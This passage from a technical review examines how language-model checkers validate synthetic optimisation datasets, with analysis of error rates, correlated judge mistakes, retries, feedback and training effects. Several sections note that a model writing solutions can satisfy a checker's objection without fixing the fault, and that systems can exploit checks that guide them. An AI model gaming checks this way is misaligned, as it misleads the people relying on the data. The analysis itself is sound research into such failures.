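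These gains do not determine the detection rate, because they also depend on what happens after a rejection. Suppose that a share p of models is correct before checking. Revision repairs a share r of the faulty models that the checker rejects, and breaks a share b of the correct models that it rejects. The change in accuracy is

(1 − p)(1 − f)r − p(1 − s)b.

Suppose, for example, that 70 of 100 models are correct. A checker might catch 12 of the 30 faulty models and raise no false alarms. If revision repairs 10 of the 12, accuracy rises to 80%. Another checker might catch 28 faulty models and wrongly reject 20 correct ones. If revision repairs 18 of the faulty models and breaks 8 of the correct ones, accuracy also rises to 80%. The first checker detects 40% of the faulty models and the second detects 93%.

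A pipeline that discards rejected items would keep 18 faulty models with the first checker and only two with the second, although the accuracy gains are the same. Both papers measure accuracy by optimal value, so some of the answers they count as correct may come from unfaithful models.

### Direct tests of language-model judges

Li and Hai tested language models as judges while evaluating their own solver-based tests. Each judge read a problem description and a written model and answered "correct" or "incorrect". The test set had 60 optimisation models faithful to expert annotations of NL4Opt problems and 132 altered ones. The table combines these results with those for OptArgus and its single-prompt baseline.

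| Checker | Language model | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, Li and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | About 72% (estimate) | 51.7% |
| OptArgus | DeepSeek-V3.2 | About 58% (estimate) | 14.7% |
| Single prompt, Li and colleagues | Qwen3-Max-Preview | About 59% (estimate) | 39.7% |
| OptArgus | Qwen3-Max-Preview | About 66% (estimate) | 27.3% |
| Judge, Li and Hai | Qwen2.5-7B | 87.1% | 53.3% |
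| Judge, Li and Hai | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 43.2% | 1.7% |
| Judge, Li and Hai | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91.7% | 20.0% |
| Majority of five verdicts, Li and Hai | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 93.2% | 11.7% |

The two groups used different problems and faults, so their figures are not directly comparable. Of the two small language models in Li and Hai's test, Qwen2.5-7B rejected most of the faulty optimisation models but also more than half of the correct ones, while the distilled model rarely rejected a correct one but missed most faults. DeepSeek V4 Flash was clearly better than either.

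The measured detection rate for DeepSeek V4 Flash may understate how well it finds faults, because the altered set includes 24 models whose changes cannot affect the decision, such as doubling every coefficient in the objective, or make no difference in the tests. Without them, the detection rate is 97.2%. The false alarm rate is less certain because it is based on only 60 correct models. DeepSeek V4 Flash rejected 12 of them, which is consistent with a true rate from about 12% to 32%.

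In most of the false alarms, the judges flagged a model for allowing fractions, although the annotations did not rule them out. Some of these objections may have been reasonable, since NL4Opt's recorded answer to the dieter's problem also wrongly allowed fractions. The test treats the annotations as the truth, so it would have counted a correct objection to such an error as a false alarm.

A checker's error rates also depend on the items it checks. Li and Hai had DeepSeek V4 Flash judge 5,769 models that Qwen2.5-7B had written for four benchmarks. DeepSeek rejected 96.5% of those with the wrong optimal value, but also 35.6% of the 1,965 with the right one. Some of these 1,965 were unfaithful, so not every rejection was a false alarm. Even so, the 20% rate from the smaller test may not apply to this collection.

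### Comparing checkers at a fixed false alarm rate

Two checkers are hard to compare when one finds more faults and the other raises fewer false alarms. Researchers who study the checking of mathematical proofs avoid this problem by comparing detection rates at a fixed false alarm rate. Checking a proof is a related task because the language model must find a faulty step in a long argument, though it does not have to compare an optimisation model with a description.

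*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) compares OSVerify, a proof checker, with other methods. In OSVerify, one agent breaks a proof into parts and flags possible errors. Another checks each one and decides whether it is real and, if so, whether it is minor or substantial. Each method was allowed to reject at most 5% of valid proofs. The experiments deliberately used a weak model, gpt-oss-120b, to imitate problems at the edge of a checker's ability.

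On proofs for the Putnam mathematics competition, a single language-model judge could stay within the limit on rejecting valid proofs only by accepting every proof, so it detected no invalid ones. A vote among 16 judgements detected 38.4% of invalid proofs, and OSVerify detected 70.4%. On proofs of research-level lemmas, the rates were zero, 35.9% and 58.0%. On a benchmark called Hard2Verify, the single judge detected 54.4%, the vote 69.2% and OSVerify 84.7%. These sets contain only 35 to 50 valid proofs each, so rejecting one or two more would exceed the limit.

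If the false alarm rate had to stay under 5%, only one of Li and Hai's judges would qualify. That model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, found fewer than half of the faults.

Stronger language models can also miss errors in proofs. Liu describes a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, that passed 12 rounds of checks by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The checker OSVerify, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, then found an error in it. Running on GPT-6 Astra, OSVerify also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it examined, and experts confirmed them. These cases show that how a checker organises its work can matter even with strong models, but they do not provide detection or false alarm rates.

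DeepSeek V4 Flash, which Li and Hai used in August 2026, is the newest checker in the optimisation experiments above. A checker built on GPT-6 Astra might do much better. The figures may also overstate how well older datasets were checked. Step-Opt-Instruct, for example, relied on GPT-4 Turbo and its own prompts, a combination that none of these experiments measured.

### Sensitivity to the prompt

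Small additions to a prompt can change a checker's verdicts considerably. OptArgus gives its specialists extra instructions about when to report a fault and when not to. When Li and colleagues removed these instructions, the share of planted faults that OptArgus placed in the right category fell from 76.7% to 56.9%. Its F1 score for naturally occurring faults in the objective fell from 0.541 to 0.020, so it almost stopped identifying them.

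One instruction tells the program specialist to report nothing if its own evidence shows that the code is right. Others describe harmless code in detail, such as code that maximises a profit by minimising its negative. Li and colleagues probably wrote these instructions after seeing false alarms on similar programs. A new kind of problem could contain harmless patterns that the instructions do not mention.

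OptArgus's low false alarm rate depended on fixed rules as well as prompts. When Li and colleagues removed the rules that filter and rank the faults its specialists flagged, the rate on correct items rose from 14.7% to 36.4%. More reasoning did not necessarily help. In Li and Hai's test, a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash that reasoned at greater length, with a matching prompt, wrongly rejected 30% of the faithful models.

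Because of this sensitivity, the evidence about which faults checkers miss most is mixed. Opt-Verifier had the most trouble with constraints. OptArgus had its highest F1 score on constraints (0.579), followed by objectives (0.541), variables (0.495) and programs (0.431), though a low F1 score can reflect false alarms as well as missed faults. Variable faults were the most common kind in the natural items, affecting 1,126 of them, and many depend on whether a quantity must be a whole number. Li and colleagues deliberately made the variable specialist cautious about flagging these faults so that it wouldn't reject sound models that allow fractions, but this caution can also make it miss real faults.

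### What a language model can read that a solver cannot

The main argument for prompt-based checking is that a solver cannot interpret the problem description. If the description requires exactly two trucks but the optimisation model allows at most two, the solver cannot detect the mismatch. A language model can compare the wording with the constraint directly, whatever numbers the problem uses.

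A language model can also supply requirements that the description leaves unstated. Liu and colleagues give the example of sending as much water as possible through a network of reservoirs. The description might list each pipe's capacity without saying that the water entering an intermediate reservoir must equal the water leaving it. GPT-4o-mini omitted this condition at first, but included it when asked for the standard model of a maximum flow problem.

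The solution check uses similar knowledge. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, a plan closed a warehouse but still scheduled it to deliver 90 units to a customer. The solver had solved the model correctly, but the model lacked a constraint linking deliveries to open warehouses. An agent given the plan identified the contradiction and suggested the missing constraint as the cause.

Experts' judgements of the natural items in *OptArgus* suggest roughly how many faults such reading might catch. Of the 4,788 items with the right optimal value, 580 (12.1%) were still wrong. The share ranged from 1.0% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 31.1% for ORLM, the language model trained on OR-Instruct's data.

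Li and Hai's results also support using language models alongside a solver. On the 108 altered models left after excluding the 24 described above, the majority vote of DeepSeek V4 Flash found 43 faults that their solver-based tests missed, while those tests found only one that the vote missed. But a solver-based rejection comes with a proof that the optimisation model contradicts the stated role of some quantity, whereas the vote is only an opinion. Li and Hai therefore suggest running the solver-based tests first and treating the language model's objections as advice.

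## What share of accepted problems is wrong when the checker makes mistakes?

The number of wrong problems that end up in a dataset depends on the checker's error rates, how many wrong problems the pipeline generates, and what the pipeline does after a rejection. It may discard the item, try again or ask for a revision. The number also depends on whether the pipeline uses accepted items to generate new ones.

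### The acceptance formula

Let p be the share of generated items that are correct. If p is 0.7, then 700 of every 1,000 items are correct and 300 are wrong. A checker with a true acceptance rate s of 0.95 accepts 665 of the correct items. If its false acceptance rate f is 0.2, it also accepts 60 of the wrong ones. The dataset then has 725 items, of which 60, or 8.3%, are wrong. In general,

wrong share = (1 − p)f / (ps + (1 − p)f).

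The numerator counts the wrong items that pass, and the denominator counts all items that pass. The table shows how the wrong share changes with p, s and f. Their values here are illustrative and do not describe any particular pipeline.

| Correct before the check (p) | s = 0.95, f = 0.2 | s = 0.5, f = 0.2 | s = 0.95, f = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.3% | 4.3% | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 8.3% | 14.6% | 2.2% |
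| 0.5 | 17.4% | 28.6% | 5.0% |
| 0.3 | 32.9% | 48.3% | 10.9% |

With the same checker, the share of accepted problems that are wrong rises from 2.3% when the generator is usually right to 32.9% when it is usually wrong. Rejecting correct problems also raises this share, because it shrinks the dataset without removing any wrong problems.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the number of correct items for each wrong one. Checking multiplies the odds by s/f. In the first example, the odds rise from 7 to 3, or 2.33, by a factor of 0.95/0.2 = 4.75, to about 11 correct items for each wrong one. A stricter checker can increase the wrong share. If stricter instructions halve f to 0.1 but reduce s to 0.4, s/f falls to 4 and the wrong share rises to 9.7%. For single verdicts from the judges that Li and Hai tested, s/f ranged from about 1.7 to 9.6.

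The rates s and f also vary with the items. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that a language model's success in recognising correct answers depends on the difficulty of the problem, and its success in detecting errors depends on the capability of the model that made them. A checker's rates on simple textbook problems may therefore not apply to a pipeline that makes its problems steadily harder.

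### Stacking two checkers

A pipeline can require two checkers to accept each item. If each accepts a wrong item with probability f = 0.2 and their mistakes are independent, both accept it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If they always accept the same wrong items, the probability stays at 0.2.

Between these extremes, the probability depends on the correlation r between their mistakes on wrong items:

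f² + r·f(1 − f) = 0.04 + 0.16r.

*Odds Law* (2026) proves that stacked checkers multiply the odds by each checker's s/f, provided their errors are independent among correct items and among wrong items. Under that condition, three of the illustrative checkers would reduce the wrong share from 30% to 0.4%. The benefit of a second or third checker therefore depends heavily on how often different language models make the same mistakes.

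### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Value matching also fails when models agree on a wrong answer, although chance matches should be rarer in optimisation problems, which have far more than three possible wrong values.

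In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine language models marked answers without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the analysis controlled for those models' accuracy. This suggests that f will be higher when the writer and checker are similar, as in Step-Opt-Instruct, which used GPT-4 Turbo for both.

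Both groups also found that the mistakes of more capable models are more alike. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern among judges that picked the better of two responses. They made ten judges by giving five small open-weight models two prompts each, and the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. These three models made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

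Choosing models from different companies may not help much. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, errors were about as correlated between frontier models from different companies as between Google's Gemini models. Kim and colleagues found only slightly more agreement between models from the same company. Changing the prompt did not help either, as the small judges' errors were just as correlated across the two prompt styles as within each.

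Combining a frontier model with a small open-weight one gave a much lower correlation of 0.07. However, the small models were right only about two thirds of the time, so lower accuracy may offset the benefit of the pair's greater independence.

The task closest to checking solver code is checking ordinary programs. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven language models judge 3,241 programs and found an average error correlation of 0.28, and 0.26 on a harder set of problems. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

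The next table applies these correlations to two checkers with the same illustrative rates as before, for a generator with p = 0.7. The calculation uses the same correlation for mistakes on correct items, which is an assumption.

| Source of the correlation | r | Wrong items that pass both checkers | Wrong share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 4.0% | 1.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, small models | 0.21 | 7.4% | 3.3% |
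| Shu, program checking | 0.28 | 8.5% | 3.8% |
| Kohli, nine judges | 0.39 | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier models | 0.56 | 13.0% | 5.6% |
| Identical errors | 1 | 20.0% | 8.3% |

These results are rough, because none of the experiments involved optimisation problems and the measured correlations combine false acceptances with false rejections. They suggest that a second checker would reduce the share of accepted problems that are wrong, but that assuming the two checkers make errors independently could make that share look two or three times smaller than it is.

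### Larger panels and repeated votes

Adding more checkers has diminishing returns. Kohli estimates that nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for independent judges.

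Stacking checkers cannot remove errors that all of them miss. If 5% of wrong items would pass any language-model checker, perhaps because every checker misreads the same phrase in the description, at least 2.1% of the dataset will be wrong when p is 0.7, however many of these checkers the pipeline uses.

Asking one checker several times and taking the majority verdict has a similar limit. Voting reduces false acceptances of wrong items that the checker usually rejects, but increases them for wrong items that it usually accepts. Suppose a quarter of wrong items pass a single check 65% of the time and the rest pass 5% of the time, so that f averages 20%. With five independent votes per item, the first group passes 76% of the time and the second almost never, so f falls only to 19%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) states more generally that, with enough attempts, voting makes accepted answers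 less reliable if it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true acceptances.

A different kind of check may be more useful than another language model. Shu also ran a fifth of each program's tests. When the panel split 4–3, replacing one of the majority's votes with the test result raised the panel's accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%, and the test result alone was right 87.6% of the time. This comparison favours the tests because Shu defined a correct program as one that passes the full set.

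### What retries do

Many pipelines retry after a rejection. For a single problem, independent retries do not change the chance that the accepted solution is wrong. If each attempt has a 70% chance of being correct, the first solution to pass is wrong 8.3% of the time, whether it is the first attempt or the tenth. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that with unlimited attempts, a pipeline's accuracy becomes the share of accepted solutions that are correct.

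Retries do raise the share of accepted problems that are wrong when some problems are harder than others. In another illustrative example, half of 1,000 problems are easy, with p = 0.95, and half are hard, with p = 0.3. The checker again has s = 0.95 and f = 0.2. On the first attempt it accepts 91% of solutions to easy problems and 42.5% of solutions to hard ones. If the pipeline discards every problem whose solution is rejected, it loses most of the hard problems, and 11.2% of the resulting dataset is wrong.

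If it keeps trying until a solution passes, every hard problem enters the dataset, and 32.9% of the accepted solutions to hard problems are wrong. For easy problems the figure is 1.1%. The two groups are the same size, so the share of wrong solutions overall is the average of the two rates, 17.0%.

| Attempts allowed | Problems kept | Wrong solutions kept | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 669 | 75 | 11.2% |
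| 2 | 831 | 116 | 13.9% |
| 3 | 905 | 139 | 15.4% |
| 5 | 969 | 160 | 16.5% |
| Unlimited | 1,000 | 170 | 17.0% |

Retries raise the number of correct items from 594 to 830 and keep hard problems that a dataset may need. But of the 331 items they add, 95 (29%) are wrong. The effect is worse if the checker is less reliable on hard problems. If f is 0.4 for those problems, the wrong share is 19.6% after one attempt and 25.3% with unlimited retries.

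In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) observed this effect in programming tasks, where the checker was a limited set of tests. For Llama 3.1 8B, they estimated that 58% of tasks were easy, with 87% of attempts correct, and 42% were hard, with 13% correct. The tests accepted every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. With these values, the formula gives the share of accepted programs that are wrong as 16.5% if each task is attempted once, and 28.4% if each task is retried until the tests accept a program.

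*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in solutions to mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B attempted each problem up to eight times, and an automatic checker accepted any solution with the right final answer. Experts then examined 100 accepted solutions from each of three groups of problems. They judged 28% wrong for problems where exactly one of the first two attempts passed, 35% where the first pass came on the third or fourth attempt, and 49% where it came on the fifth to eighth.

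These solutions can reach a correct final answer through faulty reasoning, just as an optimisation model can have the right optimal value but the wrong constraints. Two language-model judges also found more errors in the later groups, but far fewer than the experts did. They rejected 24.4% and 12.6% of the solutions in the last group, so a second check by either model would have missed many of the errors.

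A pipeline could reduce the problem by recording how many attempts each item took to pass and sending those that took the most to experts first. In the illustrative example, 11.2% of the solutions that pass on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 25.1% on the second and 31.4% on the third.

### Why feedback can make this worse

After a rejection, Step-Opt-Instruct has the language model revise its solution instead of starting again. Wu and colleagues report an average of 4.52 queries per iteration to write and check solutions. A solution that passes on the first attempt needs only three or four, so revisions were probably common.

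Feedback can help the writer repair a fault that it would otherwise repeat, but it covers only the faults that the checker detected. If a workshop model lacks both the storage limit and the sales limit, and the checker detects only the missing storage limit, the writer adds that limit and changes nothing else. The revised model is then likely to pass, because its only remaining fault is the one that the checker missed. A fresh attempt might have included both limits.

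The writer can also satisfy an objection without correcting the fault. If the objection is that the description and the constraints disagree, the writer might add a comment explaining why the sales limit is unnecessary.

Feedback can raise or lower the wrong share, depending on how well the revisions work. With the original illustrative rates, the checker rejects 240 of 300 wrong items. Suppose revision repairs 120 of these and makes another 60 pass while still wrong, and the pipeline discards all other rejected items. The dataset then has 785 correct items and 120 wrong ones, so the wrong share is 13.3%, compared with 8.3% without revision. If revision instead repairs 220 and makes only 10 pass while still wrong, the share falls to 7.3%. The pass rate rises in both cases, so a higher pass rate after feedback doesn't show whether the wrong share rose or fell.

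Any process that searches for whatever a checker accepts will tend to find wrong answers that the checker accepts as well as correct ones. More attempts and more detailed feedback help it find more of both. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that systems can exploit or overfit the checks that guide them, and that attempts to recover from errors often turn into repeated retries.

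### Reusing accepted items as seeds

Step-Opt-Instruct also adds each accepted item to the pool from which it generates new ones. An error in one item can therefore carry over to items generated from it, especially since each new solution must closely follow the original item's solution.

The acceptance formula can show whether such errors build up. Let w be the wrong share of the seeds, and assume, again for illustration, that a correct seed produces a correct new item 70% of the time and a wrong seed only 40% of the time. The average p is then 0.7 − 0.3w. With s = 0.95 and f = 0.2 as before, the wrong share of the next accepted items is

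(0.06 + 0.06w) / (0.725 − 0.225w).

If every original seed is correct, 8.3% of the first generation of accepted items are wrong. When those items become the seeds, the wrong share rises to 9.2% in the next generation and later settles at about 9.3%. If every original seed is wrong, the share approaches the same level from above, falling from 24% in the first generation to 11.1% in the second and 9.5% in the third. The share levels off because the checker removes most of the new faults in each generation and some wrong seeds still produce correct items.

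This result assumes that the checker catches inherited faults as often as new ones, which may be too optimistic. A wrong seed is in the pool because the checker accepted it, so the checker will probably also accept a new item that copies the seed's fault. Raising f to 0.8 for wrong items that come from wrong seeds, with everything else unchanged, roughly doubles the long-run wrong share to 18.2%.

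In an extreme case, wrong seeds produce wrong items 95% of the time, and the checker accepts all of those wrong items. Wrong seeds then yield an accepted item almost every time, while correct seeds do so only 72.5% of the time. The wrong share of the pool therefore grows, eventually reaching 86%, even though the checker still rejects 80% of new faults.

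## How many errors remain in finished datasets, and do they harm the trained model?

Calculating the share of wrong items in a dataset requires the checker's error rates, which few pipeline builders have measured. Reviewers can also estimate the share directly by examining the finished items. They have found errors in every benchmark and training set covered below, often in a quarter of the items or more. The harm to a trained language model is harder to measure, partly because the tests for such models also contain errors.

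### Errors in benchmarks

Xiao and colleagues had 11 experts look for errors in seven benchmarks, and at least three experts confirmed each error. The paper attributes the errors to logical mistakes in the problem description, badly defined parameters that make the optimisation model unsolvable, and wrong recorded answers. The true error rates may be higher than those reported, because the experts may have missed some errors.

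Two other groups corrected some of the same benchmarks. Wu and colleagues did so before testing *Step-Opt*. For *OptiMind*, a project to train small language models for optimisation, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had university researchers and doctoral students review three benchmarks four times over a month.

| Benchmark | Problems | Minimum error rate, Xiao and colleagues | Changes by Wu and colleagues | Share needing correction or clarification, Zhang and colleagues |
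|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndustryOR | 100 | 54.0% | 50 corrected, 23 removed | 50% |
| NL4Opt | 289 | 26.4% | 16 corrected | Not reviewed |
| ComplexOR | 37 | 24.3% | Not reviewed | Not reviewed |
| MAMO ComplexLP | 211 | 23.7% | 78 corrected, including EasyLP | 51% |
| NLP4LP | 269 | 21.7% | Not reviewed | Not reviewed |
| ReSocratic test set | 605 | 16.0% | Not reviewed | Not reviewed |
| MAMO EasyLP | 652 | 8.13% | Included above | Not reviewed |

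The third benchmark in the OptiMind review was OptMATH's test set, where 41% of problems needed changes.

The groups disagree widely about how many errors some benchmarks contain. In NL4Opt, Wu and colleagues corrected 16 problems, while the survey's experts found errors in about 76. In MAMO ComplexLP, the OptiMind reviewers changed about twice as many problems as the survey's experts had rejected, partly because the OptiMind count includes ambiguous descriptions, such as those that don't make clear whether a quantity must be a whole number.

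Some faults are easy to prove. One IndustryOR problem is to schedule six students to staff a university computer lab, with exactly one on duty at all times for 14 hours a day, Monday to Friday. No student may work more than two shifts a week. Given when each student is free, Monday, Wednesday and Friday need at least three students each, and Tuesday and Thursday at least two. That makes at least 13 shifts, but six students can work only 12, so no valid roster exists.

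Other faults produce a wrong answer that looks plausible. In one OptMATH problem, city 6 has two spare units of medical supplies and city 2 has one, while city 3 needs two units and city 0 needs one. The cheapest plan sends both of city 6's units to city 3 at a cost of 1 each and city 2's unit to city 0 at a cost of 2, for a total of 4, but the recorded answer was 6.

These rates do not measure how well prompt-based checkers work, because the benchmarks come from different sources: NL4Opt from a competition, IndustryOR from industrial cases, and NLP4LP largely from textbooks and lecture notes. The ReSocratic test set, which language models helped to write, had a lower error rate than five of the other six, though its problems are simpler than IndustryOR's. The rates do show that errors are common even in small, published benchmarks that researchers use to compare systems.

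### Errors in training data

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence about training data in *OR-PRM*. They wanted to train a language model to judge each step of a solution, but existing datasets gave weak results. To find out why, they sampled 500 items from each of four synthetic training sets.

| Training set | Minimum error rate in the sample |
|---|---|
| OR-Instruct | 31% |
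| ReSocratic | 30% |
| Evo-Step | 25% |
| OptMATH | 16% |

Evo-Step is almost certainly the dataset behind *Step-Opt*, since both have the same six authors, stepwise validation and 4,464 items. If so, at least a quarter of the items that passed prompt-based checks of the description, variables and constraints were wrong, although Wu and colleagues call such items "error-free".

A checker with the illustrative rates used earlier (s = 0.95 and f = 0.2) would leave 25% of the solutions in the finished dataset wrong if 39% were correct before checking. A less reliable checker would leave the same share wrong if the generator had produced more correct solutions. The sample does not show which explanation is correct.

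The 25% error rate is uncertain because Wang and colleagues do not explain how they judged the samples. They later passed all four datasets through a filter that relies partly on language models, and it rejected 24.9% of Evo-Step. The two rates are so close that they may come from similar checks, in which case the 25% also depends partly on language models.

The filter runs each program and compares the result with the recorded answer, then has Qwen3-8B check that the solution satisfies the constraints, and finally has GPT-4o compare the model with the description. After removing duplicates, Wang and colleagues had 8,656 items, and they found about 96% of a sample of 100 correct. With a sample that small, the true error rate could be from about 1% to 10%. The filter also rejected 54% of OR-Instruct, so it may have discarded many correct items.

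Wang and colleagues classified the errors in the IndustryOR data and attributed about 84% to modelling faults, such as missing constraints, wrong objectives and mismatched units. Another 11% were coding errors, and about 4% were results that broke a constraint or did not match the computed values. Running the program would therefore reveal only a minority of the faults.

One item that GPT-4o rejected shows how serious a modelling error can be. Three factories make three components of a product, and the company wants as many complete sets as possible, but the item's optimisation model maximises the total number of components. Its optimal solution is to make 3,920 of the first component, 1,500 of the second and none of the third, so the company cannot assemble any products.

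GPT-4o also approved a faulty item that the paper prints as an example of a correct one. A family has $7 million to invest in four properties, which cost $1.5 million, $2.1 million, $2.3 million and $4.2 million. The written model lists these costs as $150,000, $210,000, $230,000 and $420,000, so the budget no longer limits the choice. Solving the model as written would give an annual income of $147,500 instead of the correct $135,000. GPT-4o called the budget constraint correct and concluded that "all parts of the solution are accurate." The program evidently used the right costs, because its answer is $135,000. As in the samples from *Step-Opt* and *ORLM*, the fault is in the written model, and it may be a printing error.

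### OptiMind's cleaning of OR-Instruct

The OptiMind experts could not inspect whole training sets by hand, so Zhang and colleagues used language models to relabel the problems with the experts' guidance. The experts studied the mistakes that GPT-OSS-20B made on training problems and wrote short hints for avoiding them. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then solved each problem 64 times with the relevant hints, and the most common answer became the new label.

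Of 2,700 OR-Instruct items, 602 (22%) received an answer that differed from the original label, but experts did not confirm each disagreement as an error. The majority answer could still be wrong if most of the 64 attempts made the same mistake, although the hints were meant to prevent this.

Another language model, o4-mini, flagged 180 items (6.7%) as missing data. In one, six jobs had to run on particular machines, but the description did not specify which. The model filled these gaps with workable values, which experts then verified. For OptMATH, the group generated new problems and inspected three from each of 53 classes by hand.

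The result for OR-Instruct roughly agrees with other estimates. Huang and colleagues, who built the dataset, found that 25% to 30% of their samples were wrong, and Wang and colleagues found at least 31%. In a talk about Microsoft's *OptiMind*, a presenter put the error rate at up to 50% for some training sets, but the paper describes correcting up to 30% of the training data.

While reviewing benchmarks, the OptiMind experts noticed that OpenAI's reasoning models often invent reasonable values when a problem description leaves out data. These invented values could hide faults in a pipeline that relies on language models. If the description omits a machine assignment and the model writing the solution supplies one, the program runs and returns an optimum. Someone solving the same description later could choose a different assignment and get a different answer.

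### Does cleaning the training data help?

To measure the effect of cleaning, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B (trained it further on example solutions) using several versions of the training data. They compared the resulting models by average accuracy on their three corrected benchmarks, which have 469 problems in total. Each model had one attempt per problem and no hints.

| Training data | Average accuracy |
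|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 68.2% |
| Original data | 57.9% |
| Cleaned data | 81.7% |

Training on the original data made the model worse, and training on the cleaned data made it much better. The difference was 23.8 percentage points, or about 110 problems.

Wrong answers may explain only part of this difference, because cleaning also changed the solutions the model was trained on. The cleaned set used new solutions by GPT-OSS-120B, while the original set used older ones, some of which o4-mini had translated for a different solver. Training on a less suitable style of solution could lower accuracy even if every answer were right.

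Another version of the data separates these effects better. It kept the original problems and answers but paired each problem with a solution that reached the original answer, chosen from 64 written by GPT-OSS-120B. Training on this version also gave a lower score than training on the fully cleaned data, which supports the view that correcting problems and answers helps. Leaving out the fixes for missing data, the hints or the majority vote also lowered the score, so each of these steps contributed.

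The *SLAI T-Rex* group faced a similar choice and chose to repair its 10,000 training items instead of expanding the set to 100,000. Its list of errors that directly damage training includes wrong variable types, reversed objectives or constraints, missing capacity limits and mishandled ratios. The group also added a short checklist of these points to some of the repaired solutions so that the language model would learn to consider them.

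### Step-Opt's test of its validation step

Wu and colleagues also tested their validation method, but as a way to help existing language models solve the 211 problems in MAMO ComplexLP. They compared it with other prompting methods. Chain-of-Experts, the strongest alternative, divides the work among several language-model agents.

| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 10.90% | 24.64% | 46.92% |
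| Chain-of-Experts | 17.06% | 40.28% | 54.03% |
| Stepwise validation | 16.59% | 42.18% | 50.71% |

With validation, GPT-4 solved 37 more problems than with a single prompt, but GPT-4o solved only eight more. Compared with Chain-of-Experts, validation solved four more problems with GPT-4 and seven fewer with GPT-4o. The benefit of the checks depended heavily on the model and, relative to the starting score, was smallest for the most capable one.

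This experiment does not measure how validation affects training data. Measuring this would require training the same language model on two datasets from the same generator, one checked and one unchecked. Wu and colleagues expect validation to work better during data generation, where the model writing the problem can follow the seed's solution, though it can also copy the seed's faults.

In the paper's closest comparison, LLaMA-3-8B was trained separately on 3,000 items from Step-Opt-Instruct and 3,000 from OR-Instruct. The Step-Opt-Instruct items gave better results on MAMO ComplexLP (44.08% against 28.91%) and IndustryOR (32.47% against 25.97%), but worse on MAMO EasyLP (84.51% against 88.19%). Accuracy across all the test problems was 72.66% with Step-Opt-Instruct and 71.05% with OR-Instruct. The pipelines also generate problems differently, so the gains may have little to do with checking.

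A further experiment suggests that errors in the written models matter even when the program is right. Wu and colleagues removed the written models from the training items and kept the total amount of text the same. Accuracy on MAMO ComplexLP fell from 50.24% to 45.97%, a drop of nine problems. If language models learn from the written models, they may also learn errors in them, such as a wrong cost or a reversed objective.

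### Random and systematic errors in reinforcement learning

Errors in reinforcement learning rewards can be random, occasionally reversing the result by chance, or systematic, rewarding the same kind of mistake every time. Experiments with random errors have given encouraging results.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems and evaluated it on 90 others. They rewarded each program according to the share of three tests it passed, but deliberately reversed some of the results. When they reversed 20% of results, a whole group of attempts at a time, the average score stayed within one percentage point of the score from training with correct rewards. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.9 points lower to 1.8 points higher. With 30% reversed, the score was about 2 points lower, and with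 40% or more it fell substantially.

The training method, GRPO, explains much of this tolerance. The language model makes several attempts at a problem, and training encourages those that score above the group's average and discourages those below it. Let A be the strength of this adjustment for one attempt. If all the rewards in the group are reversed with probability p, the expected adjustment is

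(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A.

At p = 0.2, the average adjustment is 60% as strong but still in the right direction. At p = 0.5, it is zero.

The kind of error mattered as well as the rate. These are the best scores that Qwen3 8B reached under different rewards, where 1 would mean passing every test:

| Reward during training | Best score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.487 |
| Correct test results | 0.900 |
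| 10% of groups reversed | 0.891 |
| 10% of individual attempts reversed | 0.864 |
| 10% of individual test results reversed | 0.854 |
| Judgements of a 30B language model | 0.871 |
| Judgements of a 4B language model | 0.704 |

The last two rows come from single training runs in which a language model predicted the test results. The larger judge preserved most of the benefit of training, and the smaller one only about half.

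A wrong answer in a finished dataset stays wrong in every round of training, unlike the artificial errors that Plesner and colleagues introduced. They chose again which rewards to reverse each time a problem came up, so a mistake in one round could be offset in the next. They note that their experiments do not represent errors that persist in this way.

The four-city tour shows when a persistent error does harm. If the recorded answer were an arbitrary wrong number, such as 93, hardly any attempt would reach it. When every attempt earns nothing, none is above average, so the model would learn almost nothing from the problem. But the recorded answer was 50, so attempts that leave out the subtour elimination constraints would earn the reward, and correct attempts would not.

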